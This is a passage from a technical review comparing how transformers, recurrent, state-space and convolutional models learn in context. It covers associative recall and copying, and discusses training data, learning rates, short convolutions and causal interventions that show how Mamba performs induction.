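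In these experiments, the transformer learned one strategy at the expense of the other, except when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second most common character appeared half as often as the first. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this pattern. With this distribution, the transformer learned both strategies, memorising the common characters and reading the labels of new ones from the context. With a stronger skew, it lost the ability to learn in context.

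Chan and colleagues then trained LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks on data that had worked for the transformer, with 1,600 characters and 90% bursty sequences. They tried both types of network at depths of 2 and 12 layers, with 15 learning-rate settings for each combination. None of the 60 runs scored above chance on the in-context test. Insufficient memory is an unlikely reason, because the 12-layer LSTM had 64 memory cells per layer and the test only requires remembering which of two characters goes with which label. Chan and colleagues also argue that a stronger bias towards memorising cannot explain the recurrent networks' failure, because the transformers were at least as good at memorising.

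### The same test on thirteen architectures

In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) repeated the burstiness experiment with 13 architectures and 1,512 training runs. Besides the LSTM and the simple recurrent network, they trained a GRU (a simplified LSTM), two convolutional networks, two transformers modelled on GPT-2 and Llama 2, and newer designs such as Mamba, S4, RetNet, RWKV and Hyena (which uses long convolutions instead of attention).

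No architecture learned in context when none of the sequences were bursty. When half were bursty, the Llama-type transformer and Hyena usually learned in context. When 90% were, the GPT-2-type transformer, Mamba, RWKV and H3 (another design based on state-space models) also did so consistently. S4, RetNet, both convolutional networks and the three older recurrent networks usually memorised the labels instead, even when every sequence was bursty. RetNet learned in context in only 2 of 108 runs.

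The best run of each architecture gives a different picture. Every architecture except one of the convolutional networks then learned in context to some degree, including the older recurrent networks that had failed in the experiments of Chan and colleagues. With 90% bursty sequences, the best runs had these accuracies on new characters:

| Model | 10,000 steps | 30,000 steps | 50,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
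|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-type transformer | 94% | 94% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-2-type transformer | 86% | 94% | 91% | 70% |
| Mamba | 50% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| RetNet | 52% | 74% | 88% | 80% |
| GRU | 50% | 82% | 73% | 57% |
| LSTM | 52% | 67% | 61% | 48% |
| Simple recurrent network | 48% | 68% | 58% | 53% |

The convolutional network that never learned the task scored between 48% and 54%, so the LSTM's 67% is probably not just noise. But the ability was weak, and by 100,000 steps the LSTM was back at chance and the GRU was close to it. The GPT-2-type transformer also lost part of its ability, and Chan and colleagues had seen similar losses in their transformers. On bursty training sequences, memorised labels and labels from the context are equally correct, so a model that has memorised all the labels loses little by ignoring the context.

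Timing doesn't explain why the two studies differ, because Chan and colleagues tested their models throughout training. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to luck with the training settings. They also searched more widely, including GRUs, which did best of the older networks, and LSTMs with fewer but wider layers than the 12-layer version. When they trained on bursty sequences alone, the best GRU was still at 85% after 90,000 steps. The two studies agree that older recurrent networks usually fail on such data. The few successful runs show that these networks can learn the skill, so the failures reflect what training tends to find.

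### Prompts longer than those in training

Lee and colleagues also trained the 13 architectures on associative recall, linear regression and a clustering task, where memorising cannot help. All of them learned the easiest versions. On harder versions, the gap between the best run and the average run was again large for the older networks. The results for associative recall with 40 symbols also show what happened when test prompts were longer than the 32 examples used in training:

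| Model | Best run, 31 examples | Average run, 31 examples | Average run, 63 examples | Average run, 1,023 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 74% | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| GRU | 71% | 24% | 27% | 21% |
| RWKV | 80% | 55% | 51% | 41% |
| Mamba | 80% | 80% | 96% | 17% |
| Llama-type transformer | 80% | 80% | 61% | 3% |

The 40 symbols form 20 pairs, and each example is one of these pairs, chosen at random. After 31 examples, about a fifth of the queries concern a pair that has not yet appeared, so 80% is close to the highest possible score. After 63 examples the limit is about 96%, which Mamba reached. It did much worse on longer prompts, although these only repeat the same 20 pairs and require no extra memory. The failure must therefore come from how Mamba updates or reads its state at lengths beyond those used in training.

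Regression with 20 weights gave a similar result. The best Mamba run had a mean squared error of 0.03 after 31 examples and 41 after 1,023, the latter being twice the error of always predicting zero. RetNet's error rose only from 0.02 to 1.8. Lee and colleagues suggest that RetNet relies more on recent context, which would make it less sensitive to prompt length. Transformers also got worse on long prompts, but less so when they had no positional encoding. None of the architectures stayed accurate on long prompts in all the tasks.

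### A hidden source behind each document

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) developed the Bayesian theory and introduced an artificial language called GINC. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, an LSTM beat a transformer and Mamba on GINC. Each training document comes from one of five hidden Markov models. Such a model moves randomly between states that a reader can't see and emits a token that depends on the current state. The five models have different transition probabilities, so predicting a document well requires working out which of them produced it.

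A test prompt joins several short examples from one source, with a separator between them. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with biographies, which often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", resembles biography. The model can therefore infer that a nationality comes next, even though ordinary biographies rarely go from one person's nationality to another person's name.

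In the theory, the probability of a wrong source $\theta$ relative to the right source $\theta^*$ after $n$ examples is

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\theta^*\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}.$$

If each example is typically half as likely under the wrong source, $r_n$ is about $-\log 2$, and ten examples reduce the wrong source's odds by a factor of 1,024. The unnatural jumps between examples can mislead the model, so the main theorem requires each example to carry more information about the source than the jumps can obscure. Longer examples carry more information, so they should help even if the number of answers in the prompt stays the same. The theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly.

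Both LSTMs and transformers improved with more examples and with longer ones, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM with 28 million parameters got 95.8% right. A transformer of about the same size got 60.2%, and one with 115 million parameters got 84.7%. The LSTM's loss on ordinary documents was slightly higher than the larger transformer's, so its higher accuracy did not come from a better fit to the training distribution. With a vocabulary of 150 tokens, the LSTM was only about one percentage point ahead of the larger transformer.

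Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did well because it resembles a hidden Markov model. Exact inference on this task requires only a probability for each combination of source and hidden state, which a model can update token by token. That is the kind of short summary a recurrent state can hold. (The introduction to the paper by Lee and colleagues swaps this result with that of Chan and colleagues, and so credits Xie and colleagues with the LSTM's failure on images.)

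In-context learning on GINC depended on the mixture of sources in the training data. A four-layer transformer did not benefit from examples in the prompt if all its training documents came from a single source, or if their transitions were random. Examples also did not help when the prompt came from a source absent from training. They therefore helped the model identify a source it had been trained on, but not learn a new one.

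The number of sources in the training data can determine whether a model learns a method that works for new ones. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. With few chains, the transformer memorised them and used the context to identify the current one. Above a threshold number, it instead learned to count the transitions in the context, which also works for new chains. It kept counting only if the number of chains also exceeded a second, higher threshold; otherwise it later switched to memorising. A similar switch may explain why in-context learning faded in the image experiments.

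Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to competition between two circuits, in which the one that forms faster prevails, and suggest that the second threshold reflects how many chains the network can store. They trained only transformers, so both thresholds could be different in a recurrent model trained on the same data.

### Data and architecture together

In these experiments, in-context learning depended on the architecture as well as the training data, and whether an LSTM or a transformer did better varied by task. Transformers did better on the image task, in which a model has to match a new image to earlier ones and return the attached label, while the LSTM did better on GINC, where a model only has to identify one of five sources. No architecture learned in context without bursty sequences. The results support the weaker version of the theory, in which data make in-context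 learning useful and the architecture affects how easily a model learns to do it.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They trained the 13 architectures, at about 33 million parameters each, on 5 billion tokens of simple children's stories. In most of them, the benefit from earlier context rose abruptly during training, as it does in transformers when induction heads form. Most of these architectures have no attention heads. The transformers and Mamba benefited most. An LSTM and a convolutional network had similar overall losses but clearly different gains from context, so neither the text nor the overall loss determined this ability.

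The same models did less well on a few-shot test. Each example in the prompt paired a situation, such as a child eating ice cream, with a sentence describing her as happy or sad, and the model had to choose between the two words for a new situation. Adding examples helped only at first. When the two words were swapped throughout the prompt, so that only the examples could reveal the right answer, most architectures failed. Hyena was the exception and improved with up to five examples per word. Most of these small models could therefore use context to predict a story but could not learn a new rule from examples.

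### A genome model

Human language might have special features that produce in-context learning. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues tested this in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) using Evo 2, a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters trained to predict the next nucleotide in DNA. Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena 2, consists mostly of convolutions (*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, 2025), but layers 3, 10, 17, 24 and 31 use attention (*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, 2025). Experiments on Evo 2 can therefore show what models learn from DNA, but not whether they could learn it without attention.

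The test used 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it or flipping every bit. Each prompt gave up to 128 examples of a rule and a new string to transform. Breslow and colleagues wrote the two bit values as two random nucleotides and separated the examples with a third nucleotide. For comparison, they gave the same problems to Qwen3, a family of transformers trained on text, with random digits in place of nucleotides.

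In both the Evo 2 and Qwen3 families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo 2 models got more than 40% of the strings exactly right, and the largest Qwen3 model, with 14 billion parameters, got almost 35%. Both did better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer in the prompt.

This baseline does not rule out every shortcut. A model could often get the right answer by copying it from a similar earlier string, because the 128 examples cover half of the 256 possible strings and many of the rules ignore some of the bits. Flipping every bit is a better test, because each string has a different answer and the right one has not appeared as an answer in the earlier examples. Guessing would almost never succeed on this test. The largest Evo 2 model got 5 of 8 trials right, and Qwen3 got none.

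The comparison does not show that Evo 2 is the better learner. Qwen3 easily learns to repeat its input when arrows and line breaks separate the examples, and its scores rose sharply when the prompt used ordinary zeros and ones. Breslow and colleagues avoided these formats because Qwen3 had seen bit manipulation in its training data. Evo 2 had trained only on long sequences of four symbols, and its architecture may also suit such data. In *Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026), billion-parameter DNA models with zero to four attention layers all had lower perplexity than a full transformer, though the experiment did not measure in-context learning.

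The Evo 2 result shows that in-context learning does not require human language. Particular features of the training data may still be necessary, because DNA, like language, contains repeats and recurring motifs. Breslow and colleagues suggest that language and genomes may share the features that matter.

### A chemical reaction network

Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, simulated a system even less like a transformer. The input is a list of vectors followed by a query vector that resembles one of them, and the system has to indicate which one. The vectors come from random clusters, and the test clusters do not appear in training.

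In the simulated chemistry, several substances turn into one another. The input sets the rate of each reaction:

$$k_r=\sigma(b_r+K_r^\top z)$$

Here $z$ is the whole list joined into one long vector, $K_r$ and $b_r$ are learned, and $\sigma$ keeps the rate positive. The concentrations settle at values that depend on the rates, and a learned linear map turns those values into an answer. In the simulations, accuracy on new clusters approached 100%, although no part of the system compares the query with the items one by one.

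The smallest case shows how this works. With two substances, two items that are single numbers, $b_r=0$ and an exponential for $\sigma$, the first concentration is

$$C_A=\frac{e^{A^\top z}}{e^{A^\top z}+e^{B^\top z}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the learned vectors of the two reactions. Training moves these vectors so that one substance dominates when the first item matches the query and the other when the second does. But changing the sign of every number in the input swaps the two concentrations, even though the same item still matches. Two substances therefore cannot solve all cases, and the trained networks stayed at about 50%. Three substances allow six reactions instead of two, which was enough. In larger networks, the number of substances had to be roughly at least the number of items.

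Floyd and colleagues call this mechanism subspace projection. It shows that a network can match a query to context without attention. However, this network receives the whole context at once, with separate weights for every position, so it never has to compress a sequence into a fixed-size state. It also outputs the position of the matching item rather than the token that followed it.

As in the function-learning experiments, the training data directly rewarded matching, and its variety still affected the results. With only 250 training samples from a few tight clusters, the networks did well on new samples from those clusters and poorly on new clusters. Adding more clusters alone did not help at that sample size, because the networks overfitted to the individual samples.

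## Experiments on associative recall and copying

Associative recall and copying are artificial tasks, so a model that fails them might still handle ordinary text well. Arora and colleagues measured how much recall matters in ordinary text. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large, varied text collection. Besides transformers, they mainly studied gated convolutions, which mix tokens with long convolutions and multiply the result by a function of the current token. They counted Hyena, H3 and RWKV as gated convolutions.

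They classed a token as a recall token if it completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same text but was rare in the training data. If a text mentions Tim Rice twice, for example, the second "Rice" is a recall token. Only 6.4% of tokens qualified. Models with 125 to 170 million parameters had these perplexities:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
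| Transformer | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

Hyena and RWKV did slightly better than the transformer on other tokens and much worse on recall tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is an average over tokens, so one can calculate how much of the gap comes from recall. For Hyena, the contribution of the recall tokens and the whole gap are

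$$0.064\times\ln\frac{5.00}{2.16}\approx0.054\qquad\text{and}\qquad\ln\frac{11.60}{11.01}\approx0.052,$$

so recall accounts for all of it. The average over architectures and sizes was 82%. On recall tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters even had a lower perplexity (2.41) than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion (3.43).

To test whether recall was the missing ability, Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a simple gated convolution with about 360 million parameters. They were active only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the 9.44 of a transformer of similar size. Attention at randomly chosen tokens made perplexity worse. However, more than half of the improvement came from tokens outside the definition of recall, so either the definition is too narrow or attention also helps in other ways.

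Arora and colleagues then used MQAR to study the problem in isolation. Two-layer gated convolutions solved it only when their width was at least the sequence length, while a transformer of width 64 solved it at every length up to 512. They attribute this to the convolutions' fixed filters. The distance between a key and its repetition varies from prompt to prompt, and a fixed filter has to cover every distance at once. When they computed the filters from the input instead, the required width hardly grew with sequence length. Mamba's update also depends on the input, so this explanation does not apply to it directly, and they did not test Mamba.

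### Learning to copy

The copying theorem of Jelassi and colleagues applies only to strings too long for the recurrent state, but they also trained models on strings that should easily fit. A transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, learned to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, but Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples. With strings of up to 30 letters, it needed about ten times as many. An LSTM with 40 million parameters learned to copy the short strings but never the long ones.

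After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings got longer, while transformers declined gradually. One transformer, whose positional encoding lets some heads see only the last few tokens, was almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. Mamba's failure is not explained by a lack of room in its state, which holds about 1.6 million numbers (24 layers of width 1,024, with the usual doubling of width inside each layer and 32 state numbers per channel). A thousand random letters contain only about 4,700 bits.

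To find out how the transformer copied, Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated sequences into the strings. Repeats of up to four tokens did not reduce accuracy, but repeats of five or more did. The transformer seems to find its position in the string by matching about five tokens, as in the induction-like procedure from their proof.

A lookup task showed more directly that recurrent models do poorly when they must store a whole string before the input specifies which part is needed. The models received a string and a short sequence from it, and had to output the tokens that followed that sequence in the string. When the short sequence came after the string, the recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they made no errors at any length tested and outperformed two of the transformers. In that order, a model can look for the sequence as it reads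 the string and ignore everything else, so length alone does not explain the failures in the other order.

### A narrow band of learning rates

Okpekpe and Orvieto questioned whether such comparisons measure the architectures or the way researchers train them. Arora and colleagues had tried four learning rates for each model, and Jelassi and colleagues had tried three for Mamba. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested more closely spaced learning rates in more than 3,000 training runs. Two-layer transformers solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfectly at a few, which could fall between the values that Arora and colleagues had tried.

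With a suitable learning rate, a two-layer Mamba solved multi-query associative recall (MQAR) on sequences much longer than its width, so the rule that width must match sequence length does not hold for Mamba. The rule fits Hyena better, since Hyena still did much worse than transformers at small widths after tuning.

The ranking reversed when the models had only one layer. A tuned Mamba got 99% right and a transformer 2%, about the score from guessing at random among the 64 values in the prompt. Widening the transformer to as much as 2,048 did not help. The theorem of Sanford and colleagues predicts that one attention layer has trouble with induction, but it does not rule out success at this width, because such a layer can pass on about 33,000 bits at 16-bit precision, far more than the theorem requires for sequences of 512 tokens. A more direct reason for the failure is that the transformer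 lacked the previous-token step. Adding a short convolution to the attention keys raised its accuracy to 99%, while adding one only to the queries left it at 2%.

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that recurrent models gain from width and transformers from depth. On MQAR, transformers needed a second layer but no more width, and a third layer gave neither kind of model any further benefit. They repeated the comparison on the copying task:

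| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Jelassi and colleagues used the 24-layer shape, which may explain part of the slow learning they measured. Okpekpe and Orvieto attribute the benefit of width to a larger state. But if all these Mamba models have the same number of state entries per channel, the wide one has about 30% less total state than the deep one, though more in each layer. This suggests that the difficulty is in spreading one string over many layers, rather than in a lack of total state.

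They suspect that decay causes the sensitivity to the learning rate. If every token multiplies the old state by 0.99, less than 1% of a token's contribution remains after 500 tokens, and the training signal that reaches that token shrinks by the same factor. The delta rule without decay shrinks the state only along the current key. In their tests, DeltaNet, which uses this rule, was as robust as a transformer, and Mamba-2 was only slightly more robust than Mamba. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, since the models differ in other ways too.

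Transformers can also be hard to train on recall. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) trained two-layer softmax transformers of width 64 on a similar task. The transformers failed when training began with many pairs, and learned the task only when the number of pairs increased in stages.

### Abrupt and gradual learning

Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning appeared abruptly in their transformers, together with induction heads. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) reproduced this in a task without words. The prompt is a list of random vectors, and the last one is correlated with one earlier vector. The model must predict the vector that came right after that earlier one. In transformers with 2 to 32 layers, the loss stayed flat, dropped sharply and then levelled off. Previous-token heads and induction heads formed during the drop.

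A GRU and three newer attention-free models (S4, H3 and Hyena) levelled off at a much higher loss, even with 30 times as many training steps. Gonon and colleagues did not test Mamba. H3 and Hyena do well on the single-query version of associative recall, where the query is identical to the key. They may have done worse on this task because the query only resembles the right vector.

Okpekpe and Orvieto compared the learning curves of one-layer models on MQAR with 16 pairs. Hyena learned smoothly, with accuracy rising as the loss fell. Mamba also solved the task, but its loss curve had a sudden bump like the one that accompanies induction heads in transformers. The one-layer transformer's loss curve had such a bump too, but its accuracy did not improve. Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that the bump reflects an attempt to form induction heads that failed because the model had no second layer.

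The transformer may instead have learned to guess among the values in the prompt. This alone would reduce the loss from $\ln 8{,}192\approx9.0$ to $\ln16\approx2.8$, even though only 6% of the answers would be right. Either way, a sudden change in the loss is not enough to identify an induction circuit, since a one-layer transformer cannot contain the usual two-layer circuit.

The choice of measure can also make gradual learning look abrupt. Jelassi and colleagues counted a copy as correct only if every letter was right. Mamba's accuracy rose suddenly by this measure, but more smoothly when measured letter by letter. If each letter is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 300-letter copy is perfect only 5% of the time, but if the probability rises to 0.999, it is perfect 74% of the time.

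Recurrent models can also learn suddenly. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on children's stories, the benefit from context rose abruptly in most of the 13 architectures, including ones without attention. The shape of the learning curve therefore depends on the task and the measure as well as the architecture.

### One component at a time

Mamba and DeltaNet differ in their update rules, decay and convolutions, so comparing them cannot show which part matters. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, changed one part at a time. Their one-layer models had a width of 32, about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers. Each prompt contained up to 32 key-value pairs, followed by keys with blanks for the model to fill in. There were 26 possible values, and the best strategy without lookup would score about 0.07.

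To check that the models used the pairs, they also shuffled which value belonged to which key after training and counted how often a model still gave the old answer. The gated delta rule with a convolution did so only 3.7% of the time, about as often as by chance.

With 32 pairs and the same learning rate for every model, the average accuracies were:

| Update rule | Without convolution | With convolution |
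|---|---|---|
| Gated delta rule | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7 without its delta-rule term | 0.390 | 0.958 |

RWKV-7 is a later version of RWKV that combines decay with a term like the delta rule's. The convolution spans four tokens. It adds only about 500 parameters and no state, yet it had a larger effect than any other component.

Tuning reduced this effect for the gated delta rule. With the best of three learning rates, the model reached 0.870 without a convolution and 0.999 with one, which narrowed the gap from 0.47 to 0.13. Mamba-2 without a convolution never got above 0.172. Boesch and Wee put its remaining gap at 0.42, but they compared this tuned result with the untuned score of 0.592 for the model with a convolution, so the real gap may be larger. They used their own implementation of Mamba-2, which trained poorly. The official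 version, with its convolution, reached 0.867 at the standard learning rate and 0.955 after tuning.

The delta-rule term mattered much less once the model had a convolution. In RWKV-7, it raised accuracy by 0.26 without the convolution and by only 0.034 with it. After tuning, the remaining difference was about 0.003. Earlier comparisons between a delta-rule model without a convolution and a complete Mamba model may therefore have measured the effect of the missing convolution rather than the update rule.

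Decay had no clear effect. The delta rule averaged 0.561 without decay and 0.518 with it over 20 runs each, a difference well within the variation between runs. In the first three runs, decay had appeared to lower the average by 0.32, and Boesch and Wee still cite that figure in their discussion, although their larger sample contradicts it.

### Whether Mamba needs its convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto reported that a tuned one-layer Mamba still scored 98% on MQAR after they removed its convolution. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) instead reports that removing the convolution from a one-layer Mamba reduced its accuracy from 100% to about 6%, the score expected from guessing among the 16 values in the prompt. A convolution over two tokens was enough for perfect recall.

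The two experiments are less contradictory than they look. The model that failed had already lost its decay in an earlier step of the same experiment. Without decay or a convolution, a one-layer Mamba's state is a plain sum,

$$S_t=\sum_{i\le t}v_ik_i^\top,$$

in which each $v_i$ and $k_i$ depends only on token $i$. Shuffling the tokens leaves this sum unchanged, so the state cannot record which value followed which key, whatever the learning rate. Okpekpe and Orvieto kept the decay, which makes the state depend on the order of the tokens. They do not show how their model used this to pair keys with values.

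Boesch and Wee's result is harder to reconcile with theirs, because Mamba-2 failed without a convolution even though it still had its decay. Several differences could explain this. Mamba-2's decay is less fine-grained than the original Mamba's. Boesch and Wee also used a much smaller model and only three learning rates for this test. Their models answer at a blank after the key, so the convolution may help both to store each value under the key before it and to bring the queried key to the blank.

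Experiments on larger models support the weaker claim that the convolution is useful. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) reports that removing it from Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet models with 300 million parameters raised their perplexity. In *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), adding a two-token convolution to linear attention improved it significantly, while a third token added little, which is consistent with the convolution mainly supplying the previous token. None of these results shows which part a complete Mamba relies on for recall. Determining that requires interventions inside trained models.

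### Capacity, interference and training

A recurrent model can fail at recall for at least three reasons, each of which would call for a different remedy. Its state may be too small to hold the key-value pairs, the pairs may interfere with one another, or training may not find weights that would work.

If capacity is the limit, accuracy should fall as the number of pairs grows, and only a larger state should help. Boesch and Wee attributed such a decline to limited capacity when the gated delta rule without a convolution scored 1.000 with 8 pairs, 0.970 with 16 and 0.518 with 32. But a state of the same size could hold 32 pairs, since accuracy reached 0.870 with a better learning rate and 0.999 when a convolution was also added. Brösamle's experiment is better evidence for a capacity limit, because training increased the number of pairs in stages. A small Gated DeltaNet still failed once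 there were too many pairs, while a softmax transformer, whose memory grows with the prompt, could store them after the same training.

A better update rule should reduce interference even when the state stays the same size. The delta-rule term in RWKV-7 supports this, since it raised accuracy from 0.390 to 0.653 without adding state or parameters. The term changes only how the model writes new pairs over old ones. With a convolution, the model already reached 0.958 without the term, so little interference remained for the delta rule to remove.

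To separate the explanations further, Boesch and Wee gave two-layer models only four pairs, followed by distracting tokens in the same format and then one question. Models that could recall 32 pairs now did no better than guessing. All 45 runs, across three update rules and sequences of 64 to 256 tokens, scored between 0.014 and 0.023, where chance is 0.019. A transformer got every answer right. Limited capacity cannot explain the failure, since the state can hold 32 pairs. Gradual decay is also an unlikely cause, since it should have made accuracy higher on the shorter sequences.

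Boesch and Wee suggest that the distracting tokens overwrite the pairs because the model has not learned to ignore them. To test this, they changed only the training, varying the distance between the pairs and the question in each batch from zero up to the full length. They still evaluated the model at the full length. With this curriculum, accuracy in the best runs of the same architecture rose from 0.021 to 1.000. The architecture could therefore solve the task, but ordinary training had not taught it to.

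The curriculum succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, where success meant an accuracy above 0.8. When Boesch and Wee asked four questions per sequence but kept the distance fixed, only 1 of 10 runs succeeded. With both the curriculum and four questions, 6 of 10 did. The varied distances evidently mattered more than the number of questions, although Boesch and Wee had thought that a single question gave the model too little feedback.

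These models read the sequence in both directions, unlike ordinary language models. A version that read only from left to right succeeded in 5 of 10 runs with the curriculum and four questions. A transformer with relative position information succeeded in 6 of 10 under the same conditions, so this part of the difficulty was not specific to recurrent models.

Longer sequences required a more careful curriculum. At 256 tokens, choosing distances at random failed in all nine runs, while gradually increasing the maximum distance worked in four of five. At 512 tokens, a fixed schedule of increases failed in all six runs. All six succeeded when the distance increased only while the model's accuracy stayed high enough, so the failures at 512 tokens came from a schedule that moved too fast, not from a limit of the state.

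Boesch and Wee ran all these experiments at toy scale, using artificial tasks and models with widths of 32 or 128. At width 128, every model solved the original recall task with up to 32 pairs, so the differences between components disappeared. Boesch and Wee report that the curriculum also helped when they converted transformers with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters into recurrent models. But the converted models could recall only the kinds of token used in that training and were at chance on others, whereas an induction head works for arbitrary tokens.

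## Interventions inside small trained models

To find out how trained models perform associative recall, Aryaman Arora, Neil Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, carried out causal interventions on seven architectures. (Simran Arora, who led *Zoology*, is a different researcher.)

### Corrupting a key and restoring it

Their method compares three runs of the same model. In the first, the model reads an intact prompt $o$, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", to which the answer is 3. In the second, it reads a corrupted prompt $c$ in which another token replaces the first C, for example "A 2 K 3 F 9 D 1 C". Nothing now connects C to 3, so the model can only guess. In the third, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenters overwrite one activation $f(c)$ with the corresponding activation $f(o)$ from the intact run. They compare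 the probability of the right answer $y$ in the three runs:

$$p(y\mid o),\qquad p(y\mid c),\qquad p_{f(c)\leftarrow f(o)}(y\mid c)$$

If the third probability is close to the first, the restored activation contained what the model needed in order to answer.

The models had two layers, and the main test restored the vector that passes from the first layer to the second at a single position. If restoring the key (the first C) brings back the answer, the first layer has left the information in place and the second layer does all of the retrieval. If restoring the value (3) brings it back, the first layer has already marked 3 as belonging to C, which is the first step of two-step induction. If restoring the query (the last C) brings it back, the first layer has already retrieved the answer and written it at the end of the prompt, which the researchers call direct retrieval.

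Each prompt contained 32 key-value pairs and one query. Keys and values came from separate sets of tokens, 8,192 in total. The researchers trained models with widths from 16 to 256 on about 100,000 prompts, trying a range of learning rates, and only the answer to the query counted towards the loss. At width 256, the average probability of the right answer was:

| Model | Intact prompt | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
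|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, and BaseConv is a simple gated convolution. Based did slightly better at width 128, where it reached 98.9%.

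Attention and Based recovered only when the value was restored, which indicates induction. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena recovered only when the query was restored, so they retrieved the answer within the first layer. Hyena still scored low, so direct retrieval does not guarantee good recall. The test reveals little about H3 and BaseConv, which hardly used the key. The width-32 Mamba was an exception. Restoring its key raised the probability from 3.2% to 70.9%, close to the intact model's 74.4%, so its second layer did the retrieval.

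A model that retrieves within one layer should not need a second layer. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba got 96.3% of the answers right, compared with 91.3% for a two-layer Mamba, while one-layer attention and Based models failed. Since the one-layer Mamba did better, the two-layer model's errors are unlikely to come from a state that is too small.

Aryaman Arora and colleagues relate the lower scores of direct retrieval to Jelassi and colleagues' proof that recurrent models have limited capacity for copying. But that proof applies to any model with a fixed-size state, including Based, which scored almost as well as attention. The 32 pairs contain fewer than 1,000 bits, which is too little for the proof to explain why Mamba got some of them wrong.

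### Inside the Mamba layer

An earlier version of the paper concluded that Mamba does not solve the task by induction, but this conclusion depended on the test restoring activations between layers. In a two-layer Based model, the first layer is a convolution and the second is linear attention. If the convolution joins each key to its value and linear attention then looks up the pair, the result of the first step is visible between the layers. A Mamba layer contains both a short convolution and a recurrence, so it could complete both steps before passing anything to the second layer.

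Mamba normally uses a convolution four tokens wide. It failed when retrained with no convolution or with a width of one, which only rescales the current token. Accuracy jumped at a width of two, the smallest that includes the previous token. Based also failed when its short convolution was replaced with a long one. A short convolution is not enough by itself, because Hyena has one and still fails.

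The measured benefit of a convolution depends on the training settings, as experiments by Okpekpe and Orvieto and by Boesch and Wee illustrate. Retraining also cannot show what a complete model uses its convolution for.

The direct test was to restore activations inside a complete Mamba layer. Mamba's optimised code does not expose these activations, so for the paper's current version, revised in January 2026, the researchers loaded the trained weights into a simpler implementation. They corrupted the key as before, but restored only the convolution's output at one position.

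In nine of the ten trained models, the convolution moved information about each key to the next key. In the other model, which had a width of 32 and a learning rate of 0.01, the second layer's convolution moved it to the key's own value. In "A 2 C 3 F 9", for example, the nine models would move information about C to F, two tokens later. At F, a convolution over four tokens covers "2 C 3 F", so the layer has both C and 3 available and can write the pair to its state.

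This evidence supports the conclusion that Mamba performs induction. The convolution joins the key to its value, and the recurrence retrieves the value. The query can come dozens of tokens after the pair, well outside the convolution's window, so within that layer only the recurrent state can carry the pair to the query. Restoring the convolution's output does not show how the state stores or retrieves the pair.

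### Reading the same procedure from the weights

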